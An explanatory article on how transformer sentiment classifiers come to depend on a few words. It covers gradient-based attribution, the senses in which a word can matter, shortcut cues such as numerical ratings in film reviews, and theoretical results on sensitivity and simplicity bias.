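# Why a few words decide a language model's sentiment judgement, and how gradients are used to find them

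## What does it mean for a sentiment classifier to depend on a word?

Sentiment classification sorts texts by the opinion they express, in the simplest case into positive and negative. Film reviews are the usual test material. Many of the programs that do this well are transformers, neural networks that turn a text into a list of vectors and update the list layer by layer until a simple calculation on it gives the answer. Even a small transformer can have around a hundred million adjustable numbers, yet its answer on a given review often seems to depend on a handful of words. It is hard to tell whether it really does, partly because "the answer depends on this word" can mean at least four things, and it can be true of a word in one sense but not in another.

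### The task and its two datasets

The two usual datasets are in English. SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains single sentences from film reviews, about 20 tokens long on average. (A token is the unit of text a model takes in, either a whole word or a piece of one.) IMDB contains whole reviews, about ten times as long. Both datasets are balanced between positive and negative, so guessing would be right about half the time. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), a study of methods for explaining text classifiers, gives these figures and reports that BERT, an early and much-studied transformer, classified 93.1% of SST-2 and 93.5% of IMDB correctly.

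The label of a review follows its dominant sentiment, so a film review can contain harsh words and still be labelled positive. In toxic comment detection, by contrast, one toxic phrase is enough to make a comment toxic, however polite the rest is. SST-2 is also a somewhat simplified version of the sentiment task because it excludes reviews that annotators had labelled neutral, as Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell note in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021). Strongly worded adjectives therefore probably affect the decision more in SST-2 than they would in ordinary prose.

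The same paper includes two SST-2 sentences that annotators labelled positive. SST-2 also has human labels for the grammatical phrases inside each sentence. No phrase in "A gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is labelled negative, but "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" has three phrases labelled positive and five labelled negative.

### From words to a probability

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a design that much of the research on sentiment classifiers still uses. BERT splits the text into tokens, using a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces, and puts a special classification token in front. Each token enters the network as an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the smaller of the two main versions. The embedding is the sum of a vector for the token, a vector for its position and a vector for the sentence it belongs to (BERT can take two sentences at a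 time). So "gorgeous" has a slightly different embedding in second place than in tenth.

The vectors then pass through twelve layers, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over all the positions in the text, then adds a weighted mixture of their vectors. At "movie", for instance, a large weight on "gorgeous" would bring in whatever the layer extracts from the vector at "gorgeous". The feed-forward step works on each position separately. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe it as a bank of pattern detectors. Each one compares the vector with a stored pattern and, depending on the match, adds a stored vector of its own.

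Both steps add to the vector at a position and leave the earlier contents in the sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream: at any depth, it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. (Transformers also rescale the vectors along the way, early ones after each step and later ones before it, which makes the picture a little less tidy.)

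BERT's classifier uses only the final-layer vector at the classification token. It multiplies that vector by one row of weights per class to get the logits, the raw scores for positive and negative. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With logits of 2 for positive and −1 for negative, the probability of positive is e² / (e² + e⁻¹), or about 95%. The rows of weights are the only part added to the pretrained network. Fine-tuning, a second round of training on labelled examples (67,000 for SST-2), adjusts them along with the rest of the network.

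"Gorgeous" can therefore influence the answer only if attention carries information from its position to the classification token, directly or through other positions. This bottleneck can also leave out useful information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Behrendt and colleagues in which other tokens and intermediate layers held such information that the classification token's final vector lacked.

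A decoder, the type of transformer behind GPT-4 and ChatGPT, can classify sentiment without new classification weights. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that its basic training consists of predicting the most likely next token. One can therefore give it a review followed by "The sentiment of this review is". The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the classification is whichever of "positive" and "negative" has the higher logit. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, calls this zero-shot prompting; few-shot prompting adds worked examples to the prompt.

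The two types of model also differ in which words each position can use. In BERT, attention runs both ways, so the vector at "gorgeous" can include information from "seductive". In a decoder, each position can use only itself and the positions to its left. The vector at "gorgeous" therefore never includes information from "witty" or "seductive", which come after it, and the three words have to be combined at later positions, ultimately at the last one. The decoder's input also includes the wording of the prompt, so its answer can depend on words that aren't in the review.

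### What a gradient is

Everything between the embeddings and the logits is arithmetic, so one can ask how fast the output would change if a single number in a single embedding changed very slightly. That rate is a derivative. For "gorgeous" in BERT there are 768 of them, one for each number in its embedding, and together they form the gradient of the output with respect to that token. In symbols, for a small change δ to the embedding of token i,

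f(x₁, …, xᵢ + δ, …, xₙ) ≈ f(x) + ∇ᵢf(x) · δ

Here f is the chosen output (say, the logit for positive), ∇ᵢf(x) is the gradient for token i, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and summing the products. Gradients are appealing in large part because one backward pass through the network gives them for all the tokens, whereas deleting words one at a time takes a new run for each word.

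The approximation holds only for small δ, but changing "gorgeous" into "dreadful" requires a large δ. Points very close to the embedding of "gorgeous" generally don't correspond to any word. Researchers still use several methods to reduce the gradient to one number per token. A method that gives each token a number for its importance to one output is called an attribution, and the number is the token's score.

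### Four ways for a word to matter

The gradient directly measures *sensitivity*, which is how much a small change to the word's embedding changes the output. A word's *contribution* is its share of the final score, counted from some starting point. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with an example about money. Suppose that capital after ten years is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. C is far more sensitive to x₂, because an extra dollar there yields almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in x₁. But if someone invests $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000. Sensitivity and contribution therefore rank the investments in opposite orders, even though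 the model has only two inputs and no interactions.

The sum also uses an investment of nothing as its point of comparison. Money has an obvious zero, but words don't, so someone has to choose what represents a word's absence. This stand-in is called the baseline. It could be a vector of zeros or the mask token that marks a blank in BERT's training.

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* that calling a word "important" leaves unclear what to expect from the model. It could mean that the prediction will change if the word changes (*necessity*), or that the prediction will stay the same as long as the word stays (*sufficiency*). In their example from hate-speech detection, the word "women" in "I hate women" should be fairly necessary, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but it should have low sufficiency, since merely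 mentioning women is not hateful.

A word's necessity and sufficiency for a label can both be defined as probabilities. Necessity is the chance that replacing the word flips the label, across texts similar to the original. Sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into similar texts that lack it and have the other label changes their label to that of the original text. Both can be estimated by masking groups of words, having a language model fill the gaps, and measuring how the classifier's predictions change.

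All four senses can give different results on "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". Suppose that in an invented classifier, the positive logit minus the negative one equals −1, plus 3 for each favourable adjective. The full phrase scores 8, a 99.97% probability of positive. Without "gorgeous" it scores 5, or 99.3%. With "gorgeous" as the only adjective it scores 2, or 88%. With no adjectives it scores −1, or 27%, so the classifier's answer is negative.

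| Sense | Test | "Gorgeous" in the invented classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Nudge the word's embedding slightly | The probability hardly moves, being so close to 100% |
| Contribution | Count the word's share of the score from a baseline | 3 of the 9 points that the adjectives add |
| Necessity | Remove or replace the word | Not necessary: the answer stays positive |
| Sufficiency | Keep the word and drop the other adjectives | Sufficient: the answer is still positive |

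Even the entry for sensitivity depends on which output is measured. When the difference between the logits is 8, a small change in it barely changes the probability, but the difference itself can change as easily as it would at 0.

A real classifier resembled the invented one in that "gorgeous" was not necessary for a positive rating. Hahn and colleagues had a language model propose replacements for the word, and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, rated every resulting sentence positive. Only replacing a longer stretch made the review negative. They did not test whether one adjective would suffice on its own, though that is a reasonable guess. Whether a word is necessary always depends on the alternatives considered, and theirs were words that fit the context, such as "stylish" and "charming", because a reviewer who goes on to write "witty, seductive" is unlikely to begin with "boring".

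RoBERTa rates "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior" positive. Replacing "funny" with "bleak" flips the answer to negative, but replacing it with "honest" leaves it positive. Whether "funny" is necessary for the positive answer therefore depends on the word that replaces it. "Funny" is also not sufficient in every context, since the same model rated "Not a funny story, just bad behavior" negative.

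In practice, too, attributions and replacements can give different results for the same word. The Learning Interpretability Tool's *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for a program that displays word scores, examines a negative SST-2 sentence about an actress's performance. Two gradient-based attributions gave "actress" and "her" significant scores, but changing the words to "actor" and "his" left the prediction the same and its confidence about the same. The scores therefore did not show that the prediction required those words, or that the classifier rated the film lower because the performer was a woman. This example covers only one sentence, one small model and one alternative wording.

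Even a better attribution method may not be able to describe a classifier's dependence on words with one number per word. Ancona and colleagues asked whether the scores of any group of inputs add up to the change in output when the whole group is removed. They proved that the methods they studied meet this condition for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly. Otherwise, a single number per word can't capture the effects of words in combination.

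### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Word scores are faithful if they match what the model relies on, in whichever sense of reliance one has specified, and plausible if they match the words that people think are important. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the prediction was correct.

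Some IMDB reviews state a numerical rating in the text, and *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* cites two earlier studies in which BERT classifiers trained on IMDB learned to largely ignore the rest of the review when a phrase such as "3 out of 10" was present. The rating is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is meant to test. If such a review also calls the film dull and lifeless, highlighting those two words would satisfy most readers but misdescribe the classifier. Highlighting the rating would be faithful, and a developer could see from it that the classifier may do worse on reviews without one.

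Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinions of an explanation are not evidence of its faithfulness, since anyone who could already tell what the model relied on would not need the explanation. They also don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ by model, task and even input. For example, they suggest that a method might be unfaithful for question answering but still faithful for the sentiment of film reviews.

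## How many words does a sentiment decision rest on?

A few words can be enough to produce an answer even when none of them is necessary for it, as with the adjectives in the invented classifier above. Researchers test whether words are sufficient by keeping them and hiding the rest, and whether they are necessary by changing them and keeping the rest. Most of these tests date from 2019 to 2021 and were run on BERT and its relatives, an older generation of models.

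### Is a small part of the review enough?

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, ranked the tokens of each text by combining attention weights and gradients, and masked all but the top-ranked tokens. When they kept 30% of the tokens on IMDB, BERT's F1 score (close to accuracy when the classes are balanced) fell only from 0.957 to 0.949. The loss was larger on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where they kept 20% of the tokens, about four in an average sentence. BERT scored 0.904 there on full sentences and 0.819 with the tokens chosen by the second-best ranking method. Grad-SAM beat 0.819 by an unspecified margin.

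Thirty percent of an IMDB review is still around 70 tokens, which is more than a few. The top-ranked tokens were not indispensable either. When Barkan and colleagues masked the top 20% of tokens instead, accuracy fell by 6.5 points on IMDB and by 19.5 points on the short sentences. A long review usually states its verdict several times, so BERT could often judge it from different parts of the text.

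Shuffling a sentence keeps all its words but destroys most of its grammar. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled the words of SST-2 sentences that BERT, RoBERTa or the related model ALBERT had classified correctly. The models still classified 84% of them correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and their average confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.96. One RoBERTa classifier was as confident about "the film thrilling performances are 's" as about the original, "the film's performances are thrilling". On a task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the same shuffling reduced accuracy to 51%.

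Word order did matter for the other 16% of the sentences, but making a classifier more attentive to it gained nothing on SST-2. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped, and only then fine-tuned it on sentiment. Its accuracy on shuffled reviews dropped from 84% to 77%, so it had become more sensitive to order. On normal reviews it stayed at about 94%, whereas the same treatment improved average accuracy on the four other GLUE tasks they tried. (GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tests that includes SST-2.)

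Pham and colleagues also estimate that a single word predicts the label of at least 60% of SST-2 sentences. They started with the roughly 65% of sentences that a RoBERTa classifier labelled correctly in each of five random word orders. In each sentence, they picked the word that most supported the predicted label according to LIME, which estimates each word's effect by masking random sets of words. They then looked that word up in a dictionary of positive and negative words. The sentence was always positive when the dictionary listed the word as positive, and it was negative 94.4% of the time when the dictionary listed the word as negative.

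The 60% estimate has only limited support. The dictionary contained only 57% of the top words, so the check covers about 37% of the dataset, and the estimate seems to assume that the unlisted words would do equally well. LIME also chose each word using the model's answer, which was correct for these sentences. If a sentence contains one positive word and one negative word, LIME will tend to choose the one that matches the label. So many SST-2 sentences contain a strong word that matches their label, but this doesn't show that one could pick out that word without first classifying the sentence.

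### How many separate changes could flip the answer?

Hahn and colleagues measured necessity using sensitivity, a concept from the theory of Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return one bit. A function's sensitivity at a given string is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. Parity, which depends on whether the number of −1s is even or odd, has the highest possible sensitivity because flipping any bit changes the result.

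Words have no single opposite to flip to, and the rest of the sentence makes some replacements much likelier than others. Hahn and colleagues therefore consider all the ways of filling a group of positions, weighted by how likely each is in that context. Let f(x) be the classifier's output for text x, scaled from −1 for certainly negative to +1 for certainly positive, and let P be a group of positions. The *subset sensitivity* of P is the variance of the output when the words in P are resampled:

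s(f, x, P) = Var( f(X) ), where X agrees with x everywhere outside P

If a share q of the replacements gives −1 and the rest give +1, this variance is 4q(1 − q). It is 0 if no replacement makes the text negative, 0.36 if one in ten does, and at its maximum of 1 if half do. For "gorgeous" it was 0, since no sampled replacement changed the answer. For "funny" in the "painfully funny" review it was 0.58, because the outputs ranged from −1 (for "small") through 0.5 (for "true") to +1.

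*Block sensitivity* extends this to the whole text. One divides the text into non-overlapping groups of words, adds up their subset sensitivities, and takes the division with the largest total:

bs(f, x) = max over all divisions P₁, …, Pₖ of s(f, x, P₁) + … + s(f, x, Pₖ)

"A gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scored 0.93 and had one sensitive group. Replacing the whole run of adjectives could produce "a farce of ideas squanders this movie", which RoBERTa rated negative. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" scored 1.88 and had three groups that could each flip the answer. One was "funny", which could become "bleak". Another was "behavior", which could become "movies". Neither word is positive or negative by itself, but "a painfully funny ode to bad movies" was rated negative, so the answer can depend on a word that isn't a sentiment word. The third was the wording around "funny", as in "Not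 a funny story, just bad behavior".

Block sensitivity counts the places where a change to the text can change the answer, and each place may be one word or many. A decision can therefore depend on several words even when the score is below 1. The "gorgeous" review scores low because its adjectives all support the same judgement, so no single one is necessary. A high score means that several parts of the text are each necessary, given the replacements that would be natural there.

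### Sentiment compared with other tasks

To estimate these quantities, Hahn and colleagues used XLNet, a language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text, to sample ten replacements for each group of words. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the task then labelled the results. A text of n words has 2ⁿ possible groups, far too many to try, so they tested only runs of up to eight neighbouring tokens and combinations of larger chunks, each a seventh of the text. This gives a lower bound because it can miss sensitive groups. When they tried every group on 20 short SST-2 sentences, the average score rose from 1.35 to 1.59. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.95, so the shortcut hardly affects which sentences score higher than others.

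They applied the method to 15 tasks, with at least 150 examples of each. Sentiment and other simple text classification tasks mostly scored below 3. The highest averages came from three tasks that require some reasoning, including RTE, which asks whether one statement follows from another. One RTE example pairs a passage about Steve Jobs resigning from Apple with the statement "Steve Jobs worked for Apple". The models found five separate groups of words, two in the passage and three in the statement, that could each flip the answer, for instance by changing "Apple" to "Google" in the statement. Using a different language model to propose the replacements gave similar averages across tasks (a correlation of 0.87).

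Simple classifiers that average the vectors of all the words in a text did best on the low-sensitivity tasks, which fits the idea that such tasks depend little on how words combine. Hahn and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the block sensitivity of these classifiers. RoBERTa's performance was not associated with a task's sensitivity.

In sentiment classification, block sensitivity rose with length only for very short sentences and then levelled off, even though longer sentences can be divided into more groups. Mixed sentiment was a better predictor. For 445 SST-2 sentences, Hahn and colleagues measured how evenly the human labels of the phrases inside each sentence were split between positive and negative. Sentences with a more even split had higher block sensitivity, and length had no detectable effect once the split was taken into account. The two running examples fit this pattern,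 because no phrase in the "gorgeous" review is negative, while "painfully funny" mixes positive and negative.

All of these scores depend on RoBERTa's labels, but Hahn and colleagues wanted to measure the task rather than RoBERTa's behaviour, so they checked whether people would label the sampled texts the same way. They gave annotators the sampled versions of 60 SST-2 sentences and 30 RTE items. On SST-2 samples from XLNet fine-tuned on film reviews, RoBERTa agreed with the most common human label 85% of the time, while a single annotator agreed with it 92% of the time on average. Annotators judged 11% of the samples to make no sense. Block sensitivity calculated from human labels nevertheless correlated strongly with the original scores (0.85 on SST-2 and 0.91 on RTE). RTE remained more sensitive than SST-2, though the gap was smaller than in the automatic estimates.

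In the other experiment, thirty participants, rather than models, chose which words to change. They rewrote sentences to flip the label, then looked for other, non-overlapping sets of words they could change to flip it, with a bonus for each extra set. They found more sets in sentences with higher estimated sensitivity, and more in RTE than in SST-2. Sentence length again made no difference. The number of sets only roughly approximates block sensitivity, since it ignores how likely each rewrite is, but the result supports the finding that sentiment labels depend on fewer separate parts of a sentence than inference labels do.

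### How much text has to change?

The sentiment of even a long review may depend on only a few words. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) contains an IMDB review whose writer was "extremely tolerant" throughout the film and felt "quite sick by the end". Changing "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy" makes the review positive to a human reader.

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, searched for small changes of this kind automatically. Their program masks part of a review, has a language model fill the gaps with text suited to the opposite label, and looks for the smallest amount of masking that flips the classifier. It flipped a RoBERTa classifier on every one of 5,000 IMDB reviews, changing 17.3% of the words on average, or around 40 tokens in a review of about 230. The search doesn't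 guarantee the smallest possible edit, so the true minimum may be lower.

There is also usually more than one way to flip a review. Ross and colleagues compared human edits of 76 reviews with their program's edits. Both kinds were similar in size, at 15% and 18% of the words, and both flipped the classifier's judgement. But the program changed only 30% of the tokens that people had changed.

People don't agree much with each other about which words matter either. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDB reviews without unnecessary changes, and gave each review to two workers. The locations of the two workers' edits overlapped by 42% in the shortest reviews and by only 16% in the longest. The question of which words a long review's label rests on may therefore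 have several equally good answers.

These edited reviews also show whether a classifier relies on the words that people consider decisive. A linear classifier trained on word counts from 1,700 original reviews got 80% of the originals right but only 51% of the edited ones, about the same as guessing. It had learned to associate words such as "romantic" with praise and "horror" with criticism, and the workers generally left those words unchanged. When BERT was trained on the same reviews, its accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. It relied much more on the passages that people changed, though the drop suggests that it also used some of the unchanged text.

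Changing a word does little, however, if the new wording expresses the same opinion. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for word patterns that predict the label in SST-2 and IMDB, then had a language model remove each pattern while preserving the meaning. They could test five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB. BERT's probability for the associated label fell by less than one percentage point on average in both datasets, and no single pattern had a statistically significant effect. We would expect this if BERT responds to many expressions of praise and blame interchangeably. The result is compatible with that of Hahn and colleagues, whose replacements, unlike these, could change the sentiment. The classifier needs some favourable wording, but it seldom depends on one particular word. Ravuru and Srivastava tested only one BERT model on each dataset.

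### When a rating outweighs the review

Some decisions rest on a single token. One positive IMDB review that Ross and colleagues examined praises the film's "outstanding acting abilities", calls it "a fun, stylized movie", and ends with "7/10". Changing only the rating, to "4/10", switched their RoBERTa classifier's prediction to negative.

To see whether this was a general pattern, Ross and colleagues took the 902 reviews, out of 5,000, that their program had flipped by changing at most 5% of the words. They listed the tokens that the program had removed or inserted most often relative to how common those tokens were. Nine of the twenty entries were ratings or bare numbers, such as "10/10", "8/10" and "4". The others were mostly ordinary judgement words, such as "horrible" and "excellent". The researchers conclude that the classifier may ignore the text of a review when it contains a rating.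 Because they looked only at reviews that were easy to flip, their result doesn't show how often this happens across IMDB.

A rating is a reasonable clue to what a reviewer thought, and Kaushik and colleagues list changing it among the common human edits. In their example, the worker changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10" and also "worst" to "wildest", whereas changing the number alone was enough to flip RoBERTa's judgement. Classifiers can even learn to give an irrelevant word more weight than the rest of the review, as *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) found with actors' names planted in the training data.

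### Newer language models

Tests published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that the dependence on conspicuous words has weakened in large language models but not disappeared. The clearest evidence comes from reviews whose wording doesn't match their verdict. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) examined misclassified product reviews in French and Japanese. An encoder, mDeBERTa, had classified 39 negative Japanese reviews as positive, and 97% of these expressed the complaint indirectly or framed it positively. Large language models classified 82 to 85% of the same reviews correctly, so they could evidently often recognise a complaint without openly negative wording.

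The large models did worse on the French reviews. Each misclassified between 14 and 21 positive reviews as negative, and 67 to 79% of these contained words such as "mais" (but), "problème" (problem) or "malheureusement" (unfortunately). Typically the customer was satisfied overall but mentioned a specific fault. This looks like the older pattern, in which a few negative words outweigh the verdict, though "mais" is so common that its presence in the errors doesn't by itself prove that it caused them. Words like "but" can also be a legitimate guide to the verdict. *FLUKE* (2025), a set of robustness tests, advises its human annotators to look for them when the sentiments in a film review conflict.

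*Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) tested whether models' judgements change when a text's sentiment is reversed, using texts from low-resource, culturally specific settings. GPT-4 rewrote the texts to reverse their sentiment, usually by altering sentiment words, phrases, tone or emoji. Two GPT-4 models did as well on the rewritten texts as on the originals, with scores of about 0.98 out of 1. These scores don't show whether the models understood the whole text or relied on a few words, because a model that used only the reversed words would also get the new label right. The rewrites may also have been unusually easy for GPT-4 models, since GPT-4 wrote them.

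Word-substitution tests also give mixed results. In *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), swapping descriptive synonyms such as "stunning" and "gorgeous" caused no errors, but GPT-4o labelled "I'm really hungry" neutral and "I'm really starving" negative. GPT-4o and the GPT-4 models are now several generations old, and results on short everyday sentences or French product reviews may not carry over to English film reviews.

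## Why do trained transformers rely on so few words?

The training data, the design of the network and the order in which networks learn could each lead a classifier to rely on a few words. The data explanation has the best support. Most research on design and learning order is about sensitivity, the number of separate changes to an input that would each change the output. A classifier can have low sensitivity and still use many words, so this research bears on the question only indirectly.

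### What single words predict

Suppose that 1,000 training reviews contain the word "amazing", and 800 of them are positive and 200 negative. Before training, a classifier gives each review a 50% probability of being positive. Training reduces the loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. The average loss starts at 0.69 per review. If the classifier learns only to give reviews with "amazing" an 80% probability of being positive, the average loss falls to 0.50. Now suppose that 50 of the negative reviews contain "not amazing" and none of the positive ones do. Learning this exception as well reduces the average loss to 0.41. This second reduction is less than half as large as the first, and it requires the classifier to respond to a combination of words.

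Evidence from several words can be added up. The odds that a review containing "amazing" is positive are 4 to 1. If "gorgeous" has the same odds, and the two words occur independently among positive and among negative reviews, a review with both has odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% probability of being positive. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so each of these words adds about 1.4, the natural logarithm of 4, to the review's score. An equally unfavourable word would add −1.4. A classifier can therefore do well by giving each word a fixed score and adding them up. The linear classifier that got 80% of IMDB reviews right from word counts alone worked in essentially this way.

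Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that a real test of language understanding would not reward a model for relying on a few words. They call a task a competency problem if no single word gives any information about the label, so that p(positive | word) = 1/2 for every word. They reason that a competent reader knows "amazing" can be negated or sarcastic, and would not judge a review by that word alone.

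To show how real data depart from this ideal, they imagine someone collecting reviews from a pool in which "amazing" is uninformative. Whenever the collector draws a negative review containing the word, they discard it with probability r and draw again. Out of 50 positive and 50 negative reviews with "amazing", an r of 0.5 would leave all 50 positive ones and about 25 negative ones, so two thirds would be positive. In general,

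p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

This rises from 1/2 when r is 0 to 1 when r is 1. Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't remove the correlation, and it makes weaker correlations detectable. If we require a deviation of five standard errors, a word that occurs 100 times must appear with one label 75% of the time, but 52.5% is enough for a word that occurs 10,000 times.

Models pick up such correlations, though Gardner and colleagues tested this on inference tasks, not sentiment. They gave an ALBERT model single words instead of the sentence pairs in SNLI, a large dataset where one sentence may follow from the other, contradict it or do neither. The model gave each of these three classes an average probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most associated with that class in the data than for the 50 least associated. The difference was only 2 points for a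 RoBERTa model trained on RTE, another inference dataset with about a hundredth as many examples. However, one-word inputs are very unnatural, and the models may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

It is debatable whether "amazing" is a spurious cue in film reviews. People who write it usually did like the film, and Gardner and colleagues accept that using the correlation makes sense if the aim is only to label reviews accurately. Either way, using the word lowers the training loss, so classifiers learn to rely on it. The correlation is also hard to remove by editing the reviews. When researchers rewrote IMDB reviews to reverse their labels, individual words were about as strongly associated with the labels as before, presumably because the editors had replaced favourable words with unfavourable ones.

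Responding to strongly polar words therefore helps any model fit the data, whether or not it is a transformer. This doesn't fully explain why so *few* words would matter, since a classifier that sums polarities uses every polar word in the review, and a long review may contain dozens.

### What averaging does to a word's influence

The limit that Hahn and colleagues proved for classifiers that average word vectors is one case of a more general result, their Proposition 1. It covers any classifier of the form

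f(x) = h( average of gᵢ over all runs of k neighbouring words )

Each gᵢ turns a run of words into a vector of length at most C, and h turns the average of these vectors into a score. The function h must be Lipschitz with constant L, which means that moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most L times that distance. The block sensitivity of the classifier then has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the text:

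bs(f, x) ≤ 2L²C²k²

Changing a group of m words in a text of n words affects at most km of the vectors. Each of these moves by at most 2C, so the average moves by at most 2Ckm/n, and the output by at most L times that. The variance of the output is half the mean squared difference between the outputs for two random versions of the text, so for this group it is at most 2L²C²k²m²/n². The groups don't overlap, so their sizes add up to n and the squares of their sizes add up to at most n². The variances therefore add up to at most 2L²C²k², which is the limit.

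The same calculation shows how little effect one word can have in such a classifier. When L, C and k all equal 1, the limit is 2 for the whole text but 2/n² for a single word, or 0.00005 in a review of 200 words. Sensitivity is low because the influence is spread over the whole text, which is nearly the opposite of relying on a few words. One word can have a large effect only if L or C is large, for example if the word has an unusually long vector.

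Proposition 1 doesn't cover transformers, because attention can give some positions much more weight than others. An attention step computes a score for every position and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, using softmax, the same function that turns logits into probabilities. If all the scores lie between −1 and 1, no weight can exceed e²/n, which is 37% in a sentence of 20 tokens and 3.7% in a review of 200. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) cites proofs of a similar limit for the whole network if it lacks layer normalisation, the step that rescales the vectors. Changing one token then changes the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by n.

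In practice, the 1/n limit is not much of an obstacle. To receive half of the attention, a token's score must exceed the others by ln(n − 1), which is 2.9 for 20 tokens and 5.3 for 200, so an input ten times as long needs only a moderately larger gap. Layer normalisation can also magnify small differences, because it divides each vector by the standard deviation of its numbers, which may be tiny. Transformers readily learn FIRST, the function that returns the first bit of a string, although the limit suggests that this should be difficult.

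### Why sensitive functions are hard to learn

Transformers can represent parity but rarely learn it. Hahn and Rofin explain this using a function's average sensitivity over all strings of length n. This average is n for parity and 1 for FIRST. For MAJORITY, which returns 1 if more than half of the bits are 1, it grows with the square root of n and is about 8 for strings of 100 bits.

Their theorem connects this to what happens when one shifts all of a network's parameters very slightly in a random direction. The average squared change in the output is the *sharpness* of that parameter setting. For very long inputs, and apart from a correction that becomes negligible in wide networks,

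sharpness ≥ average sensitivity / 2n

For parity, the right-hand side is 1/2 no matter how small the shift is. If a network computes parity on long strings, networks with slightly different parameters therefore compute something else, so training would have to find the right parameters almost exactly. For FIRST and MAJORITY, the right-hand side approaches zero as the strings get longer, so the theorem doesn't imply this difficulty.

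In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness increased steadily with length for parity and was orders of magnitude lower for the other functions. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on some of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labelled by a random function, and then had them label all 1,024. The functions the transformers learned were less sensitive than the random ones, especially when there were few training examples.

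Something similar could happen with film reviews, because a dataset rarely contains two reviews that differ by one word. As Gardner and colleagues point out, such data don't determine how sensitive the correct rule is, and a learner that favours simple rules may choose one that is not sensitive enough. For instance, a sentiment classifier might learn that "amazing" is favourable without learning that "not" reverses it. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports a related failure on artificial data. When noise corrupts the input bits, the best predictions usually come from a rule less sensitive than the true function, and transformers tend to learn that rule instead.

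These results explain little about how many words a sentiment classifier uses. The theorem applies to encoders in the limit of very long inputs, and it describes the parameter space around a solution, not the course of training. More importantly, the functions it shows to be difficult are ones like parity, which judging reviews doesn't require. Counting favourable and unfavourable words resembles MAJORITY, and relying on one word resembles FIRST. The theorem doesn't imply that either is difficult.

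### What transformers learn first

Single words also have an advantage early in training. Suppose a linear classifier with one weight for "amazing" and another for "not amazing" is trained on the 1,000 invented reviews. At the start, each positive review pushes up the weight of every feature it contains by half a unit, and each negative review pushes those weights down by the same amount. Together, the reviews push the weight for "amazing" up by 300 units, but push the weight for "not amazing" down by only 25. Transformers don't have a separate weight for each phrase, but they learn from the same unequal counts.

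Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, tracked this process on SST and IMDB. They trained transformers with one or two layers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time. At different stages of training, they replaced each word in turn with random words from the vocabulary and measured how often the predicted label changed. Both kinds of network learned low-sensitivity functions first and became more sensitive as training continued.

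This increase in sensitivity is weak evidence that networks learn strong single words before combinations. A network that gives almost every review the same label has low sensitivity, so its sensitivity is almost certain to rise once it starts to learn. The measure also averages over all the words in a text, so it can't distinguish a few influential words from many slightly influential ones.

Transformers ended up with much lower sensitivity than LSTMs on random bit strings with random labels, but not on SST and IMDB. Bhattamishra and colleagues list the SST and IMDB result among the findings that don't support their hypothesis. LSTMs are also biased toward low sensitivity. Hahn and colleagues found that untrained LSTMs were less sensitive than randomly chosen Boolean functions, and that LSTMs learned low-sensitivity functions faster. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports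 that in simple feed-forward networks, the related bias toward simple functions depends on design choices, above all the activation function.

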